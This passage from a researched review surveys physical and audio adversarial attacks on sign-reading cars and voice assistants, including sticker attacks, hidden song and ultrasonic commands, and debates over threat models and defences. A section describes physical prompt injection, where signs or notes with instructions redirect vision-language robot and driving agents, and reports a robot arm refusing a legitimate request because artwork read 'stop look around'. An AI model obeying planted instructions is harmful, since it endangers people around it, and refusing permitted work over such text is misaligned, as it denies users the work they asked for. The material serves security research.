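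| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The cars displayed the clean signs on every drive. The attacks had no effect in 28 combinations and worked on all three drives in the other two. Both successes were with stop signs on the car the team calls C2, which recognised both kinds of sign. C2 still read the other four altered stop signs and all the altered speed limit signs. The attack with the best record on research models never worked, although Jia's team had reported a success on a commercial car of an unnamed model.

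The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% arises partly because the earlier groups generally averaged over video frames, whereas Wang's team judged whole approaches to a sign. Three drives are also too few to judge any one combination reliably, since a pattern that hid the sign on 60% of drives would still fail on all three about 6% of the time. The researchers replied that testing 14 signs with three drives each already took over two hours per car, and that with 30 drives each the daylight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

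The team claims that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it includes all sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four.

### Signs that a car stores until it has passed them

While looking for the reason for so many failures, Wang and colleagues found a design they call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after losing sight of it, but these cars stored a sign until they had passed its position.

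To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of hiding it throughout the approach. A fake sign with only a 10% chance of being accepted each time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of being accepted at least once.

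In practice, an attack's results in neighbouring frames are not independent, because the frames look alike. If a sticker that works in one frame nearly always works in the next, its overall rate stays closer to 90%, and the fake sign's rate stays closer to 10%. The rates for a real approach lie between these figures and the ones that assume independence.

Memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks on the rooftop either. The car that recognised only stop signs stored nothing in the memory test, yet all six altered stop signs failed against it. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did store stop signs.

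### Earlier attacks rescored

Few research groups can borrow four cars, so Wang's team devised two formulas that estimate the result of a whole approach from measurements on an ordinary detector. Divide the distance d over which the detector normally sees the sign into n equal stretches, and let fᵢ be the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. A car moving at speed v that needs a time t to store a sign gets d/(nvt) chances to do so in each stretch. The estimated success rates are then

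SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) for a hiding attack

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) for an appearing attack

Suppose a sign is visible from 30 metres, the measurements cover two stretches of 15 metres, and the car travels at 15 metres per second and takes half a second to store a sign. The exponent is 30/(2 × 15 × 0.5), or 2. If the attack works in 90% of frames in one stretch and 80% in the other, a hiding attack succeeds on 0.9² × 0.8², or 52%, of approaches. An appearing attack with the same success rates per frame succeeds on 1 − 0.1² × 0.2², or 99.96%. The usual average over frames would give 85% for both attacks.

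The exponent falls as the car speeds up, so the formula implies that the rooftop test was difficult for the attacker. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign, a distance that takes 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour and under 4 seconds at 30. If a car needs one second to store a sign, a sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would succeed on about 9% of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 68% at 30. Hiding attacks might therefore work better on a real road than they did in the car park.

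Wang's team reprinted the three attacks and measured them outdoors against research detectors at distances of up to 30 metres. They averaged the new score over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Frames, on the model it was designed for | Approaches (SysHA), same model | Frames, on six other models | Approaches (SysHA), six other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
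| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Most of an attack's failures come from a single range of distances where it works poorly. The stickers designed by Eykholt's group hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that stores the signs it detects would almost always detect this one at the closer range. Oddly, two of the attacks score higher on models they weren't designed for than on the ones they were. The last column is an average over six detectors, and a single detector that an attack fools at every distance can probably raise that average considerably.

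The new score, which counts whole approaches instead of frames, can also reverse a ranking. Zhao's group had proposed a hiding attack and an appearing attack. By frames, the hiding attack worked about three times as often as the appearing attack on the model it was designed for. By approaches, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On other models, the success rates by approach are 64.2% and 12.4%. The same group had put a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range, to make a fake sign work at more distances. When Wang's team added this feature to another appearing attack, the success rate by frames rose by about 22%, but the estimated rate by approaches rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

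### Fake signs in front of production cars

If the formulas are right, an appearing attack should work much better on real cars than the hiding attacks did. The street-art posters that Ma and colleagues designed in 2025 to look like road signs to a detector provide a test. They drove two cars from leading brands past posters that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign or, on one car, a "Children Crossing" sign. With the posters straight ahead or to one side, they drove past ten times in each arrangement, moving the car away between drives to clear its memory. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign on 97% of drives.

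This fits the prediction but doesn't prove that memory made the difference. The posters came from a newer method than the rooftop stickers, and the speed-limit poster had already fooled a research detector in almost every frame. All the drives were on a sunny afternoon. The stop-sign poster had been much less effective at night. Ma's team argues that a car's memory could still raise its success rate to 100%, but did not test this on a car.

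Making a car show a false symbol on its dashboard is also a weaker result than making it stop. Ma's team tested braking only in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for the new poster in all ten runs and never for three older kinds of fake sign. One of the three was the attack by Zhao's group, which the detector picked up only at short range, too late to affect the car's driving. SysAA would count such a late detection as a full success. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes a similar point about attacks that hide objects. Even when a detector misses more than 70% of objects, the tracking, planning and control software that uses its output may leave the car's behaviour unchanged. The paper argues for tests on complete driving hardware.

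### Noise that speech services can read

Attackers can get more feedback from voice products than from cars, because several makers of voice products also sell speech recognition as a cloud service that anyone can query. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues reported tests on ten systems that transcribe speech and two that identify speakers. Seven were proprietary services from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM, and the team treated all 12 as black boxes.

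Like the disguised commands of 2016, the attack exploits detail that people need and recognisers discard. It needs no gradient and no substitute model, only four simple operations on a recording of the command:

- cut the sound into very short windows and reverse each one;
- keep the strength of each frequency but randomise its phase, which is its position in its cycle;
- add loud tones above 8,000 hertz, which recognisers filter out before analysis;
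- speed the recording up.

Reversal works because a recogniser typically measures how strong each frequency is and ignores the order of the samples within a window. For example, a window with the samples 3 and 1 has two frequency components, the sum (4) and the difference (2). Reversing the samples leaves the sum at 4 and changes the difference to −2, which has the same strength as 2. A listener hears the abrupt joins between the reversed windows as noise. Shorter windows sound worse, but no system could transcribe commands once the windows were shorter than a millisecond.

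When the team submitted audio as files, it found a working version of every phrase it tried on every system, including "open the door" and "pay money", and usually needed fewer than ten queries to a proprietary service. It then played the most distorted versions through a loudspeaker 30 centimetres from a microphone and gave the recordings to seven of the recognisers. Google's and Microsoft's services each transcribed all four phrases, IBM's and Houndify's each transcribed three, and Wit.ai's transcribed two. DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 of its samples. One version of Kaldi transcribed none of the most distorted samples, but it transcribed all four phrases when the team used milder ones.

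These tests covered recognition services, and no assistant carried out a command. The phrases left out wake words such as "OK Google". Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test, arguing that online listeners differ too much in age, hearing and equipment. They relied instead on published research about hearing and on their own ears. But the team behind the 2016 commands had also judged by ear, and misjudged how well people would understand "Call 911". It is therefore unknown how well the newer noise hides its words from a person.

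### Songs that operate smart speakers

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial voice assistants in *Devil's Whisper*. Some of these researchers had worked on CommanderSong, which hid commands in altered pop songs. Those songs never made a commercial device carry out the hidden command, although the devices sometimes recognized a fragment such as "Hey Google".

The team's remedy was to train a small substitute for each company's recogniser, limited to ten commands. It generated the commands with text-to-speech programs, varied their speed and added noise, and sent them to the company's cloud service in about 1,500 queries. It kept the clips that the service transcribed correctly, for most services only those with high confidence, and trained the substitute on them together with some ordinary speech. To hide a command in a song, the attack then works as follows:

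1. Adjust the song so that a large open recogniser, a version of Kaldi, transcribes the command.
2. Continue from the result on the small substitute.
3. Every so often, send the current version to the cloud service, and save it if the transcript is right.
4. If nothing has worked, return to the large model and start another round.

The attack queries the service more often as the transcripts include more words of the target command. If the usual interval is 60 steps and the last transcript contained two words of the command, the next query comes after 60/(2 + 1), or 20 steps. In one run, Amazon's service first transcribed a song as "I don't", then as "notification" after about ten steps, and as the target command, "clear notification", by step 48.

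The team chose ten commands for each target, such as "Okay Google, navigate to my home" and "Echo, open my door".

| Target | Commands that worked, large model only | Commands that worked, both models |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Google Home | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| IBM's service, given recordings of the playback | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

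The last column adds up to 49 of 50 commands, the 98% success rate that the paper reports. The standard was lenient, because a command counted as a success if the device carried it out at least twice in up to 30 plays. A song that worked only 10% of the time would have about an 82% chance of passing in 30 plays. Single plays were less reliable in a separate comparison, where songs for eight of the commands worked in 46 of 80 plays with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres from the device. Each song worked between three and nine times in ten plays. An attacker who can repeat the song may not mind the failures, but each extra play gives the owner another chance to notice. The longest distance the paper reports is two metres, for a command to an Echo.

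As a control, Chen and colleagues mixed a synthetic voice into the same songs. When the voice was loud enough to work about as often as the attack, 42.9% of listeners recognised more than half of the command on first hearing. Nobody did so with the attack songs, and only 1.4% did after a second hearing. When the voice was as quiet, relative to the song, as the attack's perturbation, seven of the eight mixtures never worked. The optimisation therefore hid working commands better than mixing did, though two thirds of listeners still heard noise in the attack songs.

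### Ultrasound and the microphone

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) hid voice commands by making them inaudible. It shifted an ordinary spoken command above 20,000 hertz, beyond human hearing, and relied on the target's microphone to shift it back. The attack did not depend on the recogniser misreading the command.

Let m(t) be the command and f the frequency of an ultrasonic tone, the carrier. The attacker varies the strength of the carrier in step with the command and plays

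s(t) = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft)

An ideal microphone would output a copy of s, and a filter would then remove it as ultrasound. Real microphones and amplifiers are slightly non-linear, so their output is closer to A·s + B·s², where A and B are constants. The square of a cosine equals ½ plus a cosine of twice the frequency, so the squared term contains

½B(1 + m)² = ½B + B·m + ½B·m²

at ordinary audible frequencies. The filter removes everything near f and 2f but lets B·m through, which is the original command. The last part, ½B·m², is distortion. For example, a 2,000-hertz tone on a 25,000-hertz carrier travels through the air as ultrasound at 23,000, 25,000 and 27,000 hertz, and the 2,000-hertz tone first appears inside the microphone.

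Zhang and colleagues tested ultrasonic voice commands on 16 kinds of device with seven speech systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. With an ultrasonic loudspeaker on a laboratory bench, nearly all the attacks worked, but their range varied widely. Siri accepted commands from 175 centimetres away on an iPhone 4s, 18 on an iPhone 7 Plus and 4 on an iPhone 6s. An Amazon Echo responded from 165 centimetres, and the navigation system of an Audi Q3 from 10. Since the phones all ran Siri, the team concluded that success depends more on the audio hardware than on the recogniser. Background noise also affected success, with an Apple Watch accepting "turn on airplane mode" every time amid office noise but only 30% of the time amid simulated street noise.

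In *DolphinAttack*, the recogniser receives a slightly distorted but genuine command and transcribes it correctly, so the attack does not use adversarial examples. The fault is in the microphone, which turns ultrasound that people cannot hear into speech. Abdullah's noise is an intermediate case, because the model receives nearly the same features from it as from a normal command. Training a model to resist small perturbations would probably not stop either attack. A high success rate for ultrasound also does not show that a recogniser is easy to fool with an altered song.

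### Closed systems and software updates

A successful product test proves that a particular device could fail at a particular time, but the result can change quickly. In January 2019, Siri recognised commands from seven of the songs in *Devil's Whisper*, although the team had designed most of those songs for other assistants. By July, none of them worked. Siri then accepted only one of eight plain mixtures of song and synthetic voice, so the researchers suspected that Apple had changed it to ignore speech over music, but they could not confirm this from outside Apple.

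A company's public service may also differ from its product. Amazon's transcription service accepted only four of the ten hidden commands the team tried on it, while the Echo carried out all ten. If the researchers had tested only the service, as Abdullah's team did, they would have badly underestimated the risk to the device. In other cases, testing only the service could just as easily overestimate the risk.

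Failed attacks are even harder to interpret. When a sticker doesn't fool a car, the car's model may be robust, the pattern may have transferred poorly, or the car may have stored the sign at a moment when the sticker didn't work. Wang's team could rule out that the cars had looked the signs up on a map, because no map would include temporary signs on a car park roof. The team could not establish why C2 missed stop signs that research models usually detected, but suggested that the manufacturer might have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or might be using an older model. Because the team withheld the cars' identities, nobody else can easily check whether a later update has fixed the fault.

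### Machines that read the signs around them

Some newer robots and driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can read signs. An attacker can therefore write an instruction on a sign instead of computing a pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording, colour, font, size and position of such signs so that one sign would work across many images of a scene. Their method needed only the model's outputs and its standing instructions, which they assumed the attacker knew.

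A driving agent based on GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians when someone held up a sign reading "Proceed", but it drove on after a slight change to the sign's colours. In simulation, the optimised signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% against a driving agent and 72.8% against a drone looking for a place to land. On a real robotic vehicle, Burbano and colleagues succeeded at least 87% of the time in their best conditions. The vehicle was a research platform, so the result doesn't show how a commercial car would behave.

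In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) left written notes near a robot that sorts objects. They tried 20 notes in three layouts. Some notes redefined the task or claimed to come from someone in authority. The models planning the robot's actions often mentioned a note in their written reasoning without following it, but they rarely followed a note they hadn't mentioned. Models differed in how often they noticed the notes and how often they followed them.

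Ignoring all text would not make a robot safe either. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two trials with a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, the arm was told to put a toy rabbit in a box and did so despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In the other, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The same system made opposite mistakes, though two trials are too few to give an error rate.

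Tests of commercial multimodal models that accept voice input have so far used audio files. In a 2026 paper on hijacking audio-language models, Chen and colleagues sent altered recordings to three voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, without playing them through a loudspeaker. They had computed the attacks on two of the agents using local copies of the corresponding models, so these were barely black-box tests. The third agent, Mistral's larger one, combined the same audio component with a different language model. For a type of misbehaviour the team calls auditory blindness, the attack succeeded 88% and 97% of the time on the first two agents and 57% on the third. The team had selected recordings that already worked on its local models.

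## How the physical and audio results changed threat models

In early attacks on image classifiers, researchers assumed, often without saying so, that the attacker could change every pixel slightly and pass the file to the model. Later work limited the attacker to altering an object's surface or playing sound through a loudspeaker, added constraints beyond the size of the change, and measured success across many viewing or listening conditions. Researchers also began to ask how a model's wrong output would affect a whole car or voice assistant. Some named the physical or audio experiment that changed their approach, but for others the only evidence of influence is that the experiment came first.

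### Surfaces and sound sources

Sharif's team switched from perturbing the whole face to perturbing eyeglass frames because printing errors would have obscured a faint perturbation. Eykholt's team used a mask to confine the perturbation to the road sign because someone who puts stickers on a sign cannot alter the scenery behind it.

An attacker with a sticker can make images that an attacker limited by ε cannot, and vice versa, so a model that withstands one may fail against the other. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, an ε of 8 lets the attacker change all 10,000 pixels by up to 8 levels each. A sticker covering 5% of the image lets the attacker set 500 pixels to any printable value but leaves the other 9,500 unchanged.

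Speech researchers made a similar distinction. Carlini and Wagner could alter every sample of a recording, whereas the attacker in Li's study controls only a loudspeaker, not the speech it interrupts.

### Limits that ε does not express

A printer can't reproduce every colour that an ε bound allows, and Sharif's non-printability score built that limit into the attack. Eykholt's team adopted the score a year later. This reuse is good evidence of influence, and it has continued. *AdvScene* lists object masks, total variation, the non-printability score and EOT among the common tools for designing patches in 2026.

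Schönherr's team took hearing thresholds from research on human hearing and supplied every attack as an audio file, so the use of these thresholds in threat models owes more to that research than to tests in real rooms. The usual measures of perturbation size had worked poorly for sound. Abdullah and colleagues point out that a recording can have a small L2 norm and still sound jarring.

### One perturbation for many conditions

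The requirement that attacks work across conditions came from an exchange in July 2017. Lu's team doubted that adversarial examples would keep working as the view changed, and Athalye responded with an adversarial cat picture that remained effective across different views.

The new requirement also changes what a robustness test should calculate. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of worst-case loss:

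E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], averaged over examples (x, y), with x′ within ε of x

Here the attacker sees each example x and then picks the most damaging x′. Someone who makes a sticker has to choose one perturbation δ before knowing the distance or the light, which reverses the order of the two operations:

max E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ], averaged over conditions t, with the maximum over δ

Suppose one sticker works only in sun and another only under cloud, and each kind of weather occurs half the time. An attacker who could swap stickers with the weather would always succeed, but one who had to leave a single sticker up would succeed half the time. Computing a new perturbation for every photograph is like swapping stickers, so a test that does this overestimates the physical threat.

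Attack design changed faster than testing did. Yuan and Zhang argue in *AdvScene* that EOT and printability scores help people generate better patches but don't solve the problem of evaluating them. They propose evaluating one fixed patch across controlled changes of view. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises studies that present isolated successes or report video-frame success rates that readers can't compare. Researchers broadly accept that an attack should work across conditions, but they haven't agreed on which conditions to test.

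### The argument against invisible changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, used several physical and audio experiments to criticise the defences of the time. They found that well over fifty papers followed the same standard rules, in which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it by at most a small ε.

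Their argument begins with a demand. Anyone who claims that a defence improves security should name a real system and an attacker with a reason to attack it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such cases and sorted them by what the attacker has to preserve:

| What the attacker's input must be | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a given original | None found |
| The same content as a given original | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
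| Unsuspicious to a person | A hidden command to a voice assistant while its owner is in the room |
| Any input with a required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

They found no product or service where an attacker needed to make a completely indistinguishable change. A subtle change can give an attacker deniability or delay discovery, but an attacker who fails with one can make a more obvious change or start from another input.

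Even an attacker whose changes had to be invisible would have no reason to keep them within ε. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it is a large change by any of the usual norms because each pixel takes its neighbour's value.

The remaining premise is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A driver avoiding traffic cameras can use a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate. Attackers can also submit unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on such inputs.

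Gilmer's team concluded that resistance to small perturbations has no clear relationship to security when nobody knows the attacker's limits. They advised researchers either to adopt a realistic threat model or to present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning. They also tested the strongest known defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated ε of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the background around each digit defeated the defence every time, and drawing a line across the image at a random angle defeated it after a median of six attempts.

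Sharif's frames and Eykholt's stickers were plainly visible, which supports the claim that attackers need not hide every change. But Gilmer and colleagues also point out that the stickers took much more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign would have. They object to the glasses on similar grounds, arguing that an impostor who faces both a camera and a guard would prefer a disguise that fools both.

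Known attackers appear to have mostly used simple methods. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of others. In a later fraud case, the suspect wore wigs. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. However, the sample could have missed optimised attacks, because it excluded pages that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, and optimisation is a good way to produce such confidence.

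The assumption that attackers will use the easiest method also depends on who else is watching. A bag over a stop sign also hides it from human drivers, so somebody will probably remove it sooner than a few stickers. For an appearing attack, the simpler alternative is a copy of a genuine sign, or even a T-shirt with a sign printed on it. A poster like those of Ma's team is worth the trouble only if passers-by must not recognise it as a sign. For voice assistants, Gilmer's team gave two conditions for a disguised command to be worth using: a person is present who must not become suspicious, and the device does not confirm the command aloud. If either fails, an ordinary spoken command may work just as well.

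### Why researchers still use small perturbations

In the critique, co-author Goodfellow disagreed with his colleagues' suggestion that a model with more errors among its possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that an attacker cares about how easy an error is to find. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces only one altered version of each image, a tiny fraction of all possible images, but that version nearly always fools an undefended model.

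On this view, the value of a defence depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose a defence loses 2 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 38 on attacked ones. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, the defence is worth using when 38p exceeds 2(1 − p), which happens when p exceeds 5%. In a real comparison that Goodfellow cites, the threshold was 7.1%. The calculation assumes that attackers use the method in the test and that all errors are equally harmful.

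In 2019, Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow and their co-authors made a broader defence of small-norm tests. They accept that the threat model is "highly limited" and doesn't match real attackers well. But it is precise enough for one group to prove another's claims wrong, and they argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

A small ε also saves labour. An image that has barely changed can keep its old label, so a computer can score any number of attacks without a person relabelling each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended their small-norm test as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones, but Gilmer's paper acknowledges that it had not done so by 2018.

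Carlini's team gave two reasons to test a system's worst-case behavior even if no one will attack it: to measure how far machines still fall short of people, and to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attack searches for it directly.

The physical results weaken one step in this defence, the claim that a model that fails against small changes must also fail against realistic attackers. That would follow if realistic attackers could do everything a small-norm attacker can, but a sticker cannot change the background pixels, and a camera may erase changes that worked in a file. Failure in a small-norm test is therefore a warning that physical attacks might work, and confirming that they do requires a separate test.

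### What evaluators should state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks anyone who proposes a defence to describe the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to justify any limit on the size of changes. If the defence is meant for security, the threat model should describe a realistic adversary. Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, though the defender may keep a replaceable secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input. Attacks should target the whole defence. Results should include accuracy on clean inputs and a curve of attack success against perturbation budget. For each example, evaluators should count the best attack they tried.

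For defences that claim general robustness, the checklist adds random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions, and increasing amounts of noise. None of these tests involves a printer, camera or loudspeaker.

Kurakin, Athalye, Carlini and their co-writers said they produced this checklist because other researchers had quickly shown that most published defences did not work as claimed. Those failures, rather than the physical experiments, prompted the demand for stated threat models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already called for precise threat models without unrealistic constraints in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), after attacking seven defences. However, the checklist cites Gilmer's paper where it says that small-norm limits differ from real threats, so the physical results influenced it at least indirectly.

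### A contest without a limit on size

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed dropping ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. Tom Brown had led the work on the toaster patch the year before. The paper described a contest in which a model would classify pictures as birds or bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture they liked.

Without a limit ε on the size of the change, an altered image can't be assumed to keep its original label, so people have to label it. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two classes and the model confidently chose the other. A single such mistake would break a defence. Models could abstain when unsure, but they would have to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of clean pictures, so they couldn't abstain every time. Attackers would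 receive the complete model and its code. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Its leaderboard lists a defence from December 2019 that scored 100% on all three. In April 2020 the organisers were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a status note preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms. A December 2025 listing of *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* shows that the code last changed in September 2020, so the full contest apparently never started.

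The idea continued in other forms. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) allowed large, visible changes as long as people could still recognise the picture, on the grounds that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small.

The contest's link to the patch is weaker than Brown's role suggests. The proposal cites Gilmer's paper but neither the patch nor the turtle. The contest allowed visible changes but didn't involve a camera, since contestants would have uploaded files.

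### A threat model for speech

Abdullah, Warren and their colleagues proposed a separate framework for speech in 2020 because attack papers made such different assumptions, often without stating them. It describes an attack by:

- its goal, which may be any error or one chosen output;
- its method, which may follow the model's gradient, estimate the gradient from queries, exploit differences between hearing and feature extraction, or use something else, such as ultrasound;
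- how much of the sound the attacker changes and how much of the transcript changes as a result, from one speech sound to a sentence;
- what a person hears, which may be nothing, noise, or an apparently clean recording;
- the number of queries, and whether they return a transcript or probabilities;
- the medium, distance, surroundings and equipment.

The framework also divides the attacker's knowledge into five parts: the task, the preprocessing, the features, the model and the decoder. A white-box attacker knows all five, while a black-box attacker knows only the task. A "no-box" attacker knows none of them, like someone who expects a surveillance system to transcribe their phone calls but can never query it.

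Abdullah and colleagues classified 18 attacks in this way. They listed nine as tested only on files, eight as played aloud and one as sent over a telephone network. They included the 2016 white-box noise attack among the file-only attacks, although Carlini's team had made it work through a loudspeaker. Correcting that entry raises the number of attacks that had worked through the air to nine, half of the total.

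The researchers also asked each attack's creators about conditions that the papers had left out. Qin's and Schönherr's teams had not tested how distance, equipment or surroundings affected their file attacks, and believed that the attacks would fail in such tests. These answers are opinions, but the creators had little reason to understate how well their own attacks worked.

This framework gives much more weight to the physical channel than the 2019 checklist does. It rates an attack as stronger if it survives a lossy medium, travels farther, works on varied equipment and needs less knowledge of the target. The checklist tells people testing a defence to give the attacker as much knowledge as possible. The two approaches are compatible because an attack is more alarming when it needs little knowledge of the target, while a defence is more convincing if it holds against an informed attacker.

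Speech researchers now often treat a result as incomplete if the attack has been shown to work only as an audio file. Protopopov (2026) writes that attacks that exist only as uploaded files have limited practical value.

### Physical attacks in the NIST taxonomy and in benchmarks

The 2025 NIST taxonomy provides voluntary guidance and a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats altering an input to a trained model as control of the test data, whether the attacker edits a file or attaches something to a sign.

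Vassilev and colleagues give physical attacks one paragraph, which describes Sharif's glasses, Eykholt's stickers and *ShapeShifter*, an attack by Chen's team that disguised stop signs from a detector. They mention EOT under transfer between models, which is odd because the method deals with angles and viewpoints. Their entry on audio evasion gives only Carlini and Wagner's attack, which worked on audio files. Their introduction refers to people with glasses being misidentified in "high-security settings", which overstates a laboratory experiment. The founding vision experiments are clearly part of the official vocabulary, but Vassilev and colleagues do not sort attacks by whether they are physical.

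General robustness benchmarks followed the small-norm tradition. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robustness to max-norm perturbations, L2 perturbations and common corruptions. It evaluated more than 120 models and left other threat models as possible extensions.

Physical attacks have more specialised tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images and some physical trials. The researchers describe it as the first benchmark for patch defences, which would put the first one eight years after Brown's patch.

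For sound, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a dataset recorded with three loudspeakers, priced from about $50 to $300, and three kinds of microphone. The recordings were made in a soundproof studio to isolate the effects of the equipment. The dataset therefore covers the medium and equipment parts of Abdullah's framework well, but provides little evidence about noisy surroundings.

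### From a model's output to a system's behaviour

A better sign classifier won't protect a car from an attacker who knocks the sign down. Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs also blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack signs they should have. Designers already need a control system that can handle a missing sign, and that system may also limit the harm from an adversarial sticker.

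Gilmer's paper credits the 2016 study of hidden voice commands with suggesting that a device notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which protects the user without changing the recogniser. Similarly, a phone that unlocks by face can combine an ordinary picture with a depth map.

Wang's tests of commercial cars are another documented case of physical results changing how researchers evaluate attacks. The failed attacks led the team to discover that the cars remember signs they have detected, so the team began scoring attacks over a car's whole approach to a sign.

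### Two threat models written out

The table below describes two attackers, one who uses a sticker and one who uses a song. The numbers are illustrative, but anyone who reports a success rate would have to specify most of them.

| | Sticker on a stop sign | Song played near a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A car drives past without registering the sign | The voice assistant opens a web page of the attacker's choice |
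| Starting point | The existing sign at one junction | Any song |
| Permitted changes | Black and white stickers on up to 20% of the sign | Any change to the song, but no control over other sounds |
| What people may notice | Drivers can still read the sign, and nobody removes the stickers for a week | The owner is in the room and may hear noise, but no command |
| Knowledge | Full access to a research detector, none to the car's | The brand of assistant, and 1,500 queries to the company's speech service |
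| Conditions | From 50 metres to the stop line, at 40 to 55 km/h, by day and night | Up to 6 metres away, with an ordinary loudspeaker and people talking |
| Attempts | One design, which stays in place | Three plays |
| Rest of the system | The car has no map of stop signs, and the driver does not intervene | The phone is unlocked and acts without asking for confirmation |
| Success | The share of approaches on which the car never registers the sign | The share of trials in which at least one play opens the page |

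The 6-metre distance for the song comes from Abdullah's team, who give the average American room as 11 by 16 feet. The diagonal of a room that size is just under 20 feet (about 5.9 metres), so an attack that works at 6 metres would cover it from corner to corner.

These attacks are worth considering because the attacker must limit what people notice. Otherwise, the attacker using a sticker could cover the object with a bag, and the one using a song could speak the command. The number of attempts matters almost as much. A song that works in 30% of plays has a 66% chance of working at least once in three independent plays (1 − 0.7³), while the attacker using a sticker gets only one try on each approach.

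Time can also help the defender. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who move before the defender from those who move after. If the stickers stay up for a week, a manufacturer could photograph them and retrain its detector, so the threat model should specify whether the car's software may change during that week.

To test a defence, an evaluator would change only the row on knowledge, giving both attackers the target model and the details of the defence. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within the threat model that a defence claims to cover. Hiding the sign under a bag would show that the car has a problem, but it would not break a defence against stickers. An ultrasonic command would likewise fall outside the threat model for the song, which assumes an ordinary loudspeaker.

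## Defences tested against physical and audio attacks

A defence can stop every published attack and still fail against an attacker who takes it into account. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works and is limited only by the threat model. A test without adaptive attacks shows only how the defence performs against attackers who don't know about it.

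### Averaging over a random defence

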